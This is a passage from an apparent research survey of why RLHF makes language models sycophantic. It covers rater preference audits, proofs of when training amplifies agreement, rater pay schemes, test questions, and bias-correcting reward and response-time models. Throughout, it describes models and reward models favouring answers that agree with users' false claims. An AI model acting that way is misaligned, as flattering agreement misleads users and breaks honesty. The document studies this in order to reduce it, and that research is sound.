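In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) checked whether agreement with the user was warranted. They used a language model to judge how valid the user's claims were and how much each answer agreed with them, in more than 40,000 examples from three datasets. Their main measure is the share of pairs in which the preferred answer agreed more than the other answer, minus the share in which it agreed less. They also flagged answers that should have challenged a claim but didn't.

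The last column of the table is a further calculation from their counts. It covers only pairs in which exactly one answer had this flag.

| Dataset | Who judged | Gap for all agreement | Gap for inappropriate agreement | Share choosing the flagged answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowdworkers in the role of the user | +10.6 points | +2.3 points | 58% |
| Chatbot Arena | People using the site | +8.6 points | +2.0 points | 55% |
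| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 points | +0.1 points | 50% |

Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the preference for agreement is weak and often strongest where agreement is appropriate. But the gaps for inappropriate agreement are small partly because, in at least 80% of pairs, either both answers were flagged for it or neither was. When only one answer was flagged, a modest majority of raters in the first two datasets picked it. The answers also differed in other ways, so these majorities don't measure the effect of agreement alone. The flags are also uncertain, because different AI graders agreed only moderately about them.

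Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, conjecture, but haven't tested, that raters favour agreement more when they judge answers to their own prompts. A rater who wrote the prompt is likely to hold any misconception in it, which an independent rater may not share.

The audit found mixed evidence on whether people favor agreement more when they judge answers to their own questions. The overall gap was slightly smaller in Chatbot Arena, where people do this, than in HH-RLHF. For false claims about moral or interpersonal matters, however, the gap was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. The datasets also differ in their prompts, participants and instructions, so a fair test would randomly assign the same pairs of answers to the prompt's author or to a stranger.

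### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues also work out when a preference for agreement in the labels makes a trained model more sycophantic. Take a prompt $x$ from a user who is mistaken, and suppose that every answer either agrees with the mistake or corrects it. Draw one agreeing answer $y_1$ and one correcting answer $y_0$ from the starting model, and let $P(y_1\succ y_0)$ be the share of raters who prefer the agreeing one. The bias statistic is the average log-odds over all such pairs:

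$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,y_0}\left[\log\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

If the Bradley–Terry formula fits raters' choices exactly, the log-odds of preferring one answer to another equal the difference between their scores. $B(x)$ is then the average score of agreeing answers minus the average score of correcting ones. When $B(x)$ is positive, a small amount of training increases agreement.

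$B$ can be negative even when agreeing answers get most of the votes. Suppose raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the rest, where that answer is absurd. Agreeing answers get 54% of all votes, yet $B$ is −0.09, because the few pairs where raters almost always reject the agreeing answer count for more in log-odds.

With stronger training, the highest scores matter more than the average. For any penalty coefficient $\lambda$, training increases agreement exactly when

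$$\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\mid y\text{ agrees}\big]>\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r(x,y)/\lambda}\mid y\text{ corrects}\big].$$

Suppose all answers that correct the user score 0.5, while 90% of answers that agree with the user score 0 and 10% score 3. Agreeing answers score lower on average, at 0.3. If the starting model agrees half the time, training at $\lambda=10$ lowers that share to 49.6%, but training at $\lambda=1$ raises it to 64% because it makes the few agreeing answers that score 3 much more likely.

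The analysis assumes unlimited labels, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and training that finds the exact optimum. If Bradley–Terry fits only approximately, a small positive $B$ may not be enough. Shapira and colleagues prove that agreeing answers still score higher on average if

$$B(x)>\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's average error in predicting raters' shares on these pairs, and all actual and predicted shares lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. With an average error of two percentage points and $\delta=0.2$, the threshold is 0.125. A 53% majority for agreement, with log-odds of 0.12, would fall just short. Uneven sampling error can cause this kind of misfit.

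The researchers tested how often reward models favour agreement by generating, for each of many prompts, 64 answers that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Selecting the highest-scoring of several answers increased agreement on those prompts and reduced it on the others, as the theory predicts. The experiment measured reward models rather than raters, so it doesn't establish where the models' preference for agreement came from.

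Much of the sycophancy in finished models may come from training before the preference stage. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three small open models on three sycophancy benchmarks after each stage of training. Training on example answers had already brought sycophancy to at least 92% of its level after preference training. The preference stage raised it in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. But the chosen answers in the preference data still scored higher than the rejected ones on an internal measure of sycophancy for all three models.

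These results don't rule out an indirect effect of human labels. Yang and colleagues note that many of the example answers came from other models that were trained on preferences. Some preference labels also come from AI. GPT-4o rated new answer pairs for Tülu 3, one of the three models.

AI feedback can favour agreement with the user even when the instructions discourage it. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) asked language models to rank answers according to Anthropic's published principles for Claude. The reward they fitted to these rankings still favoured sycophantic answers. Adding a penalty for sycophancy to the reward made the trained models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions.

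### How a small shared lean grows

Even a slight lean in the labels can have a large effect after training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* models a lean shared by raters who work under strain. Suppose 20% of labels come from strained raters, who are 15 percentage points more likely than usual to choose a certain kind of answer. The overall share then rises by $0.20\times15=3$ points, for example from 50% to 53%. The reward model learns a gap of

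$$\log\frac{0.53}{0.47}\approx0.12.$$

Training multiplies the odds of the favoured answer by $e^{0.12/\lambda}$. The table shows the effect on a model that starts out equally likely to write either answer. The values of $\lambda$ are illustrative and don't come from the paper.

| Penalty coefficient $\lambda$ | Odds multiplied by | Share of favoured answer after training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.1 | 53% |
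| 0.25 | 1.6 | 62% |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 77% |
| 0.05 | 11 | 92% |

More raters wouldn't remove this preference for answers that agree with the user, and majority voting would make it worse. With 101 independent raters per pair, the favoured answer would win the majority vote about 73% of the time.

The lean may also be hard to detect if raters share working conditions. In one of the paper's examples, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgments within a group, and provide only about as much information as 48 independent raters. If each rater contributes one label, the standard error of the observed share is about 7 percentage points instead of 1.6, so a three-point lean would be too small to distinguish from noise.

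The paper presents a hypothesis and a plan for testing it. It reports no newly collected preference labels, and its values for the size and frequency of the lean are illustrative. It distinguishes strain from sycophancy, and suggests that distressed raters may reward emotional validation whether or not an answer endorses the user's beliefs. The arithmetic applies to any shared lean, including one towards agreement, but it doesn't show that such a lean exists.

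### What sampling error can explain

Symmetric sampling error would weaken a preference for agreement but couldn't create one. Errors that mostly favour one answer can produce a wrong majority, as when most raters miss a false claim, but that claim is in the same answer whatever the user believes. Suppose one user says a diet works, another says it doesn't, and raters compare the same two answers in both cases. If raters overlook a mistake in the answer supporting the diet, that answer benefits in both cases, whereas a preference for agreement would help it only with the first user.

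Comparing the two cases would separate these effects. If 70% of raters choose the answer supporting the diet for the first user and 50% for the second, the log-odds are 0.85 and 0. Their average, 0.42, reflects everything that favours this answer regardless of the user's view, such as quality, length or errors that raters missed. Half their difference, also 0.42, measures raters' preference for agreement with the user.

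None of the human studies above kept both answers fixed and changed only the user's view. The regression by Sharma and colleagues gives indirect evidence, because matching the user's beliefs predicted raters' choices across prompts with many different views. Models can follow the user in either direction. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a model agreed with one side of a tea-versus-coffee question in 100% of trials and with the other side in 95%, but that result is about a model's answers, not raters' choices.

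### Whether biased recall rescues the sampling account

A defender of the sampling account could reply that raters sample considerations from memory, and that the user's view affects which ones come to mind. A rater who reads that a diet works may think of friends who lost weight on it, while one who reads that it fails may think of friends who gave up. Raters who share the user's view may also find supporting reasons easier to recall. The sampling account would then explain why the direction of the bias follows the user's view.

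To see what this implies, suppose two answers are equally good and the noise level is 1. Each consideration that supports the user's view favours the agreeing answer by 2, and each opposing one favours the correcting answer by 2. The rater recalls $k$ considerations and averages them. If a share $m$ of the considerations that come to mind support the user, the average perceived gap is

$$\mathbb{E}[D]=2m-2(1-m)=2(2m-1),$$

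which doesn't depend on $k$.

| Considerations recalled | Share choosing agreement, balanced recall ($m=0.5$) | Share choosing agreement, biased recall ($m=0.6$) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 50% | 57.6% |
| 5 | 50% | 58.6% |
| 25 | 50% | 59.5% |
| Unlimited | 50% | 59.9% |

Biased recall produces a preference for agreement about as large as the one in the HH-RLHF data, but the small sample doesn't cause it. Recalling more considerations makes the preference slightly stronger, because random error then hides less of the bias. The preference comes from which considerations come to mind, which the sampling logit equilibrium doesn't explain. Adding $m$ as a parameter would let the model fit almost any such preference, but the model would lose its main advantage over models with arbitrary errors, which is that payoffs and sample size determine the errors.

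*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also models sycophancy as a sampling problem, but its aim is to explain how agreeable answers shape users' beliefs. It doesn't test whether raters recall a biased sample when they compare answers.

An experiment could test whether raters prefer answers that agree with them because of biased recall or because they enjoy agreement, by giving half of them a balanced list of considerations before they choose. If biased recall causes the preference, the list should weaken it, whereas extra time to think may not. If raters simply enjoy agreement, the preference should persist despite the list. In the 500-person study, those who preferred the sycophantic AI mostly valued feeling understood, which points towards enjoyment, at least for people talking about their own concerns.

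## Raters who are paid or judged by agreement with others

A rater whose pay or next contract depends on matching other people's labels has to guess what those people will choose, as players do in Osawa's population games.

### How companies check raters

Casilli (2025), in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*, reprints an investigation by Varsha Bansal, who spoke to ten current and former raters at GlobalLogic, a contractor for Google. One rater compares pairs of chatbot answers that other raters also judge, and those who disagree hold a "consensus meeting". The rater said that in practice "the more domineering of the two bullied the other into changing their answers". GlobalLogic had roughly 1,500 raters in 2025, but Bansal doesn't say how many attend such meetings. Google replied that the ratings help it measure its systems and don't directly affect its models,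 so they may not be training labels.

*HIT Review Policies* describes a setting on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, that automatically scores workers by how often they match the majority answer. In its example, three workers answer four questions, and the one question without a majority doesn't count. One worker scores 100% and the others 66%, so a client who rejects all work below 70% would reject the work of two of the three workers. According to Edelman, Moss and Rosenzweig, rejected workers get no pay and their approval rating falls. *HIT Review Policies* is for a retired version of the software, but Amazon's *Review Policy Use Cases* also covers the setting. Amazon doesn't say how many clients use it, or whether any of them collect preference labels.

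Test questions with known answers are better documented. *Optimal Testing for Crowd Workers* (Bragg, Mausam and Weld, 2016) says that clients on crowdsourcing marketplaces routinely mixed in such questions, typically as 10–30% of each worker's tasks. That figure is old and covers all kinds of tasks.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes checks by experts as the industry's usual form of quality control for preference labels, but gives no figure. Reviewers can also be other workers. *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese-language article about people who train AI, follows a woman who wrote model answers for the data company Mercor and whose work then went to others for review. OpenAI applied a similar check before the work began, by setting an agreement cut-off for hiring InstructGPT raters.

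All of these accounts describe raters who learn about others' judgments only after choosing, if at all, from a meeting, a rejection or a correction.

### Choosing by length or by facts

Suppose raters earn a bonus for agreeing, and each follows one of two rules, choosing the longer answer or checking the facts. Two raters earn 2 each if both choose the longer answer, 1 each if both check the facts, and nothing if their rules differ, as in the messaging-app game.

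Raters who go by length always agree with each other. If fact-checkers pick the better answer 85% of the time, two of them agree on about 75% of pairs. If length is unrelated to accuracy, a rater who goes by length agrees with a fact-checker half the time, as expected by chance. A bonus of four times the amount by which two raters' agreement rate exceeds one half would then pay, on average, 2 when both go by length, about 1 when both check facts, and 0 when one does each.

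Let each rater observe one other person's rule and assume that everyone follows it, with a noise level of 0.5.

| Rule observed | Expected pay, length | Expected pay, facts | Chance of choosing length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Length | 2 | 0 | $\sigma(2/0.5)=98.2\%$ |
| Facts | 0 | 1 | $\sigma(-1/0.5)=11.9\%$ |

If a share $x$ of raters go by length, a rater observes that rule with probability $x$. In equilibrium the share reproduces itself:

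$$x=0.982\,x+0.119\,(1-x),\qquad x=\frac{0.119}{0.119+0.018}\approx 0.87.$$

The equation is linear, so 87% is the only solution, and the share of raters who go by length approaches it from any starting point. If everyone begins by checking facts and all raters choose again each round, 12% go by length after one round, 22% after two and 67% after ten.

On pairs where the longer answer is worse, 89% of these raters choose it, compared with 15% if everyone checked facts. Their labels reverse the correct ranking, and a reward model trained on them would score the worse answer about 2.1 higher than the better one. Raters would agree with each other 80% of the time on these pairs, compared with 75% if they all checked facts, so a developer who measured quality by agreement would conclude that the labels had improved.

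### Why very small samples leave one convention

The equilibrium share is 96% with two observations and 97% with three. As in the app game, the threshold is one third, so in a sample of up to three, one person who goes by length is enough to reach it. Each additional such person raises the chance of choosing length by no more than the one before, so the curve that gives the next share from the current one never gets steeper. Because the curve also starts above zero and ends below one, the next share equals the current one at only one point, which is the equilibrium.

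With larger samples and little enough noise, a group that starts out checking facts can keep doing so. At a noise level of 0.5, even fully informed raters would have only one convention, so small samples don't explain the loss of the second. Small samples matter below a noise level of about 0.32. At 0.25, for example, 98% of raters who observe one other person end up going by length, whereas fully informed raters could keep checking facts.

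Most raters go by length because agreeing on it pays more, regardless of which rule is more accurate. If the payoffs were swapped, 87% would check facts. A developer can therefore change the outcome by changing the pay. Suppose test questions add 1 to what a fact-checker earns, whatever the other raters do. A rater who observes the length rule now expects 2 from going by length and 1 from checking facts, while one who observes fact-checking expects 0 from length and 2 from checking facts. The share going by length falls to 13%.

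### Payments that reward honest comparisons

Even without a convention, paying raters for agreement can discourage honesty. In the earlier example with one false claim among 20, raters who check five claims choose the flawed answer 55% of the time. A rater who finds the false claim and knows how often others miss it can therefore expect to match another rater 55% of the time by choosing the flawed answer, but only 45% of the time by choosing the sound one.

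Economists and computer scientists have designed payments to avoid this, under the name *peer prediction*. They use other people's reports to make honesty pay when nobody knows the right answer. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed one for pairwise comparisons. Suppose Ana compares answers A and B, Ben compares C and B, and Cleo compares C and A. Write $s=1$ if a rater prefers the first answer named and $s=-1$ otherwise. Ana's payment is

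$$s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Ben}}-s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Cleo}}.$$

If Ana prefers A, she has some reason to think that A is good and B is poor, so she should expect Ben to prefer C to B more often than Cleo prefers C to A. If Ben chooses C and Cleo chooses A, Ana gets $1+1=2$ for reporting A and −2 for reporting B. If both choose C, or neither does, she gets 0 for either report. The developer can add a fixed amount to each payment so that nobody loses money.

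Raters who all pick the first answer without reading would earn the full bonus under a scheme that simply rewards agreement. Under Chen, Feng and Yu's scheme they earn $1-1=0$, because a penalty cancels the bonus. Chen, Feng and Yu prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, and that no other equilibrium in which everyone uses the same strategy pays more. They assume that if most people prefer A to B and B to C, an even larger majority prefers A to C. They also assume that raters are similar enough for one person's preference to predict another's.

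Chen, Feng and Yu tried the formula on existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 249 people chosen for their similar backgrounds. More than 75% of these people would have received a positive payment for reporting their real preferences, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. Nobody was working for this payment, so the test doesn't show how people would have behaved if they were. They expect the scheme to suit judgments of chatbot answers, where they think people broadly agree, and to work less well where tastes are polarized.

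The scheme doesn't remove the length convention, however. Suppose the three answers are equally likely to come in any order of quality, their lengths are unrelated to quality, and honest raters are right 85% of the time. Ana's average payment is then:

| Ana's rule | Ben and Cleo compare honestly | Ben and Cleo choose the longer answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest comparison | 0.33 | 0 |
| Longer answer | 0 | 0.67 |
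| Random choice | 0 | 0 |

Except in the last row, these payoffs are those of the coordination game divided by three. Choosing the longer answer has the highest payoff because length puts the three answers in a consistent order, while honest raters sometimes contradict one another. The theorem still holds because it covers only raters whose reports depend on their own comparison of the answers, and length is a second signal that everyone can see.

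Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, identify conditions under which simple pay for agreement encourages honest ranking. Each rater ranks several answers and earns more when more pairs are in the same order as in a randomly chosen rater's ranking. Honesty is a rater's best response when the others are honest, provided that each rater is more likely to see any two answers in the right order than in the wrong one and that errors don't favour particular answers. This holds however raters feel about risk, because honesty improves the whole distribution of payments and not just the average.

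These conditions fail when most raters miss a flaw. The stronger result, that honesty also pays better than other shared strategies, requires that raters can't coordinate on an outside ordering of the items, such as their length.

### What test questions can do

A test question ties pay to a known answer instead of a colleague's choice. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, model a rater who judges a fraction $\theta$ of pairs carefully and flips a coin for the rest. If careful raters choose A with probability $p$, the observed share is

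$$P(\text{A})=\theta p+\frac{1-\theta}{2}.$$

Carelessness of this kind compresses the share toward 50%. If $p$ is 88% and the rater is careful half the time and guesses at random otherwise, the share falls to 69%, but the majority is still right.

The company can't see $\theta$, so it estimates $\theta$ from $n$ test questions and pays a bonus if the estimate passes a threshold. The rater weighs the bonus against the effort. A longer test makes the payment more predictable, but only slowly, because the rater responds to a more accurate test by easing off until only a small safety margin remains. Ignoring constants, that margin is about 2.1 standard errors with 100 test questions and 3.0 with 10,000. A rater who works as hard as the company wants can still fail, with a probability that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$. Going from 100 to 10,000 questions therefore reduces that probability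 about fourteenfold.

In theory, paying raters for each correct test answer works better than paying them for reaching a threshold. Liu, Wang and colleagues prove that the company's loss from not seeing effort directly then shrinks in proportion to $1/n$. However, Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that a threshold gives the company clearer control over how careful raters are.

Their analysis also implies that test questions need clear answers and must look like the ordinary ones, so that raters can't save their effort for the test. They suggest using pairs on which an existing reward model is very confident. On most of the six datasets they tried, such a model agreed with the recorded preferences for over 90% of the pairs in its most confident tenth. But if earlier raters favoured length, the model may be most confident where one answer is much longer, and raters could then pass the test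 by choosing the longer answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend that human experts filter the selected pairs, which would help if the experts check facts.

In one experiment, 90 people recruited through Prolific each chose the safer answer in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were test questions, and participants who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The test questions looked ordinary for half the participants, while for the other half the same questions included an instruction to select a particular answer.

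| Test questions | Accuracy on other pairs, passed | Accuracy on other pairs, failed | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary-looking | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

People who passed were more accurate on the other seven pairs. With 45 people per group, the four-point advantage of ordinary-looking questions could easily be due to chance. Everyone was eligible for the bonus, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the bonus made anyone more careful. The researchers also chose pairs with fairly clear answers, and raters who get these right may still miss a well-hidden mistake.

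*Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes a similar check for unpaid users, who see answers from a stronger and a weaker model. A preference for the stronger model's answers counts as a sign of careful judgment. If that model also writes longer answers, a user who always picks the longer one would pass the check.

### How far real labelling resembles the game

The coordination game assumes that raters observe one another's rules, but at best they see labels, usually for pairs they won't judge again. A label for the longer answer is only weak evidence that a rater goes by length, because a rater who checks facts also chooses the longer answer about half the time. If raters start out thinking both rules equally likely and update correctly on one label, a label for the longer answer raises the probability of the length rule to two-thirds, and a label for the shorter one reduces it to zero. With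 the same payoffs and noise, 81% of raters end up going by length, compared with 87% when they observe the rules directly. The convention persists, but only if raters regularly see such labels and think in terms of these two rules.

The model fits reviewers less well, because they aren't a random sample of raters. In the example, 12% of raters go by length if they all learn only from a reviewer who checks facts, and 98% do if that reviewer goes by length. Raters adopt the reviewer's habits instead of selecting a convention among themselves. A consensus meeting may work similarly if the more forceful person usually wins.

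Raters may also agree because they rely on the same tool. Two raters who ask the same chatbot will often give the same label, even if neither has seen the other's answer. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several of OpenAI's thousands of contractors lost their work because they used AI to do it.

Nobody appears to have tested whether paying raters for agreement creates conventions among people who compare AI answers. A suitable experiment would use pairs in which the longer answer contains an error that raters can find. It would randomly assign separate groups to flat pay or agreement pay, and show some raters in each group a few of their colleagues' earlier labels. If a convention forms, the share of raters choosing the longer answer should drift from round to round, and drift more under agreement pay than under flat pay. The flat-pay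 groups are essential because raters may also copy a colleague's label when they think the colleague noticed something they missed.

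## Reward models that allow for rater error

If raters misjudge answers because they check too little of each one, a developer who knew how much they check could recover more accurate scores from the same labels. In an earlier example, 77.5% of raters chose an answer that was better by 2, and Bradley–Terry fitted a gap of 1.24. A reward model that included the raters' sampling error would fit the correct gap of 2. No published reward model appears to include a sample size, but researchers have tried other ways to allow for error.

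### What a correct model of error can recover

Some of the theory comes from work on robots that infer people's goals by watching them. In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) simulated people with known goals and various biases, such as short-sightedness. When the robot's model of a person included the correct bias, the robot often inferred the goal better from biased behaviour than from perfect behaviour.

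Their driving example shows why. A simulated driver has one of four goals, some of which put more weight on speed. A driver who plans seven steps ahead merges between two cars whatever the goal, so the robot learns almost nothing about which goal the driver has. A driver who plans only three steps ahead goes off the road to overtake if the goal puts enough weight on speed, and merges otherwise. That difference gives the robot about half the information it needs to identify the goal.

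Noise in preference labels can help in the same way. Raters who always chose the better answer would split 100 to 0 whether the true gap in quality was 1 or 3. With logistic noise of scale 1, they split 73 to 27 when the gap is 1 and 95 to 5 when it is 3, so a developer with enough labels can estimate the gap.

The benefit depends on having the right model of human error. When the robot treated systematically biased people as merely noisy, its conclusions could be worse than if it had ignored their behaviour. In many cases it did much better when it assumed the right kind of bias, even if it got the strength wrong.

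But no model can recover information that the labels don't contain. In the earlier example, the answer with one false claim among 20 looks better than its rival by 1 to anyone who misses the error. The table varies how much the false claim lowers the answer's value.

| Cost of the false claim | True gap | Share choosing the flawed answer, all claims checked | Share choosing it, five claims checked |
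| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 50.0% | 56.0% |
| 3 | −2 | 11.9% | 54.8% |
| 30 | −29 | About 0% | 54.8% |

Raters who miss the error choose the same way however serious it is, and almost all who find it reject the answer. Even a developer who knew exactly how raters sample couldn't tell from these labels whether the false claim would cause a user minor inconvenience or lead them to take a lethal dose.

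### How much a wrong model costs

In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked how far off the inferred reward can be when the assumed model of a person is slightly wrong. They measured the model's error as the KL divergence between real and assumed behaviour.

Their first, pessimistic result is that even a tiny error in the robot's model of a person can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Suppose a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and the robot sees one choice. The person behaves as the robot assumes, except that with one extreme goal they are a billion times more likely to pick a number within a window $10^{-12}$ wide around the observed choice. Even with that goal, only about 0.1% of choices fall in the window, so the model is almost right. Yet a choice in the window is overwhelming evidence for the extreme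 goal, and the robot doesn't account for it. Hong and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice, since the person's behaviour must differ from the model at exactly the choices the robot happens to see.

Their second result is more reassuring. If $\theta^*$ is the true reward parameter and $\tilde\theta$ the inferred one, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta-\theta^*\|^2\le\frac{2}{c}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\text{real behaviour}\,\|\,\text{assumed behaviour})\big].$$

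The constant $c$ is a lower limit on how sharply the logarithm of each choice probability curves downward as the reward changes. The result requires $c$ to be positive, which rules out, for example, a person who switches from vanilla to chocolate as chocolate becomes more valuable to them, then switches back as its value rises further. Consistent with the result, better models of the player gave smaller reward errors in simulations and in a moon-landing game with ten human players.

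The same measure applies to the two rater examples above. When 77.5% of raters choose the better answer instead of 88.1%, the model error is 0.04 and the squared error in the fitted gap is 0.58. When 54.8% choose the flawed answer instead of 11.9%, the model error is 0.53 and the squared error is 4.8. The reassuring result therefore helps little with missed flaws, because the standard rater model is far from right there. The condition on $c$ also fails, since the share choosing the flawed answer levels off at 54.8% as the flaw gets worse.

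### Discounting labels that look biased

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, gave each label its own rationality parameter $\beta$. An AI judge estimates the probability $d$ that the rater's choice reflects a cognitive bias, and a formula turns this into

$$\beta=\sigma\big(c\,(d_0-d)\big),$$

where $d_0$ is a threshold and $c$ now sets how abruptly $\beta$ falls around it. The reward model then trains on the usual loss, with each score gap multiplied by that label's $\beta$.

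They used two sets of questions designed to provoke biased answers. BRU has 205 questions covering eight biases, and CogBias has about 29,000 covering 29. A classic example is the Linda problem, which describes a politically active philosophy graduate. Most people say that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible.

Horter and colleagues assigned the labels themselves instead of collecting them from human raters. They paired a correct answer with a biased one for each question and, in the main experiment, recorded three labels favoring the biased answer and one favoring the correct answer. They then trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model. The table shows how often the language model answered CogBias test questions correctly. Before this training, it answered 42.4% correctly.

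| Correct to biased labels | Fixed $\beta=1$ | $\beta$ set by the judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

On BRU, the figures at 1 to 3 were about 10% and 49.2%, from only 21 test questions. Neither other fixed values of $\beta$ nor random values did better than $\beta = 1$.

The loss function explains why a single $\beta$ fails to correct the bias and a per-label $\beta$ can succeed. With three biased labels for each correct one and $\beta=1$ for every label, the fitted gap is 1.1 in favour of the biased answer. With $\beta=0.1$ for every label, it is 11. A single $\beta$ changes the scale of the scores but never their order. To change the order, a correct label needs more than three times the $\beta$ of a biased one. The CogBias settings, $c=30$ and $d_0=0.40$, easily meet this condition if correct labels have $d=0.3$ and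 biased ones have $d=0.5$. The correct labels then get a $\beta$ of 0.95 and the biased ones get 0.05, and the fitted gap is about 2.6 in favour of the correct answer.

In effect, the method filters out most of the biased labels and learns from the rest. It can't reverse a biased label, because $\beta$ is never negative. If every label on a pair favours the flawed answer, that pair still pushes the reward model towards that answer, however low $\beta$ is. The experiment avoided this problem because every question had at least one correct label.

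The method also depends heavily on the judge. On the 21 types of bias where the judge picked out the biased answer more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by more than 80 percentage points compared with a fixed $\beta$. On the four types where the judge was close to guessing, it rose by one point at most. A judge that can identify the biased answer could also label the pairs itself, and Horter and colleagues don't compare their method with that simpler option.

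One of their variants set $\beta$ by how likely the question was to provoke bias, regardless of which answer the rater chose. This is closer to the sampling model with symmetric error, which also gives each pair one level of noise whichever answer wins. The variant got 9.4% of BRU answers right, compared with 9.9% for a fixed $\beta$ and 54.6% for a version that judged only the chosen answer. Pair-specific noise can correct the order of scores when every majority is right, but it can't correct a wrong majority.

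Nor do these biases look much like sampling errors. Someone can read every word of the Linda problem and still get it wrong.

### Choice as a gradual build-up of evidence

Response times offer a more direct way to study sampling. In the drift-diffusion model, a standard account of quick decisions in psychology, a person collects noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough. If $v$ is the difference in value and $W$ is random noise, the evidence after time $\tau$ is

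$$E(\tau)=v\tau+W(\tau),$$

and the person chooses A when it reaches $a$, or B when it reaches $-a$. A more cautious person has a higher $a$. With noise of standard size, the model gives

$$P(A)=\sigma(2av),\qquad \text{average time}=\frac{a\tanh(av)}{v}.$$

The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a noise level of $1/(2a)$. Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025), in *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, give this link to logit choice as one reason economists should care about the model. This link also means that logit noise need not come from a careless final choice, since all the randomness in this model comes from the evidence. Unlike in the sampling logit equilibrium, the sample size varies, because people look for longer when the options are close.

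Response times are most useful when raters almost always agree. At $a=1$, increasing the gap from 2 to 3 raises the better option's share only from 98.2% to 99.8%, but cuts the average response time by 31%. In *Preference Learning with Response Time*, Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025) prove that estimation error grows exponentially with the size of the rewards when the estimates use only choices, but much more slowly when they also use response times. Their experiments used synthetic data and partly synthetic data on preferences between images.

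Times could also separate small differences from hidden ones, which choice shares can't do. Score each choice of A as $Y=1$ and each choice of B as $Y=-1$. When a person stops, the accumulated evidence is $aY$, which on average must equal the drift multiplied by the average time $T$. Therefore

$$v=\frac{a\,\mathbb{E}[Y]}{\mathbb{E}[T]},$$

however noisy the evidence is. Suppose 73% of raters choose A in each of two pairs. In one pair the gap is 0.5 and the evidence has standard noise. In the other the gap is 1 and the noise has twice the variance. At $a=1$, the average time is 0.92 in the first pair and 0.46 in the second, and the formula gives the right gap for both.

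Long answers can distort estimates based on response time, though. If raters need twice as long to gather the same evidence, the split between A and B stays the same, but the average time doubles and the estimated gap halves. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) allows for a fixed time in which raters take in the question before they start gathering evidence. A fixed time suits pictures better than essays, and Sawarni and colleagues acknowledge that the time may vary with the text.

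### When the few who notice decide fastest

The formula above assumes that all raters have the same drift. Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, let drift vary from rater to rater and show how to recover the average drift. They count each choice as $+1$ or $-1$ and multiply it by a weight based on response time, with the fastest choices counting most. They prove that this works even if each anonymous rater supplies only one label, as long as all raters are equally cautious. They also show how to estimate the raters' shared level of caution from the response times.

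The method that weights each choice by its speed was meant for differences in taste, but in principle it could also correct a majority that sampling has misled. In the example with one false claim among 20, raters who check five claims perceive gaps that average −2, the true value. The method would recover this value if the perceived gaps are the raters' drifts. Choices alone give 0.19 and the simpler formula, which pools all raters, gives 0.26, so both get the direction wrong.

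This correction works only if the raters who find the error decide about five times as fast as the rest. Real raters who find it may be slower, since finding a mistake can take a lot of reading. They must also treat the error as a sign of other errors. If they count it only once, they perceive a gap of −2, and the average favours the flawed answer by 0.25. If every rater misses the error, response times can't reveal it.

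*Time will tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) had already shown that choices and response times together can reveal which option people prefer, without any assumption about the shape of the noise. This matters because choices alone can't rule out lopsided errors. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves that a reward model can't always adapt to a new kind of rater from example labels alone, but can if the examples include response times.

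### Response times from real people

Echenique and colleagues tested their 2026 method on 13,793 choices that 98 people made between a smaller sum of money today and a larger one later. They estimated each person's preferences separately, averaged them, and then tried to recover that average from choices with the names removed. With 5,000 choices, the estimate that used response times pointed about 3.6 degrees away from the average, and the estimate from choices alone pointed about 6.5 degrees away.

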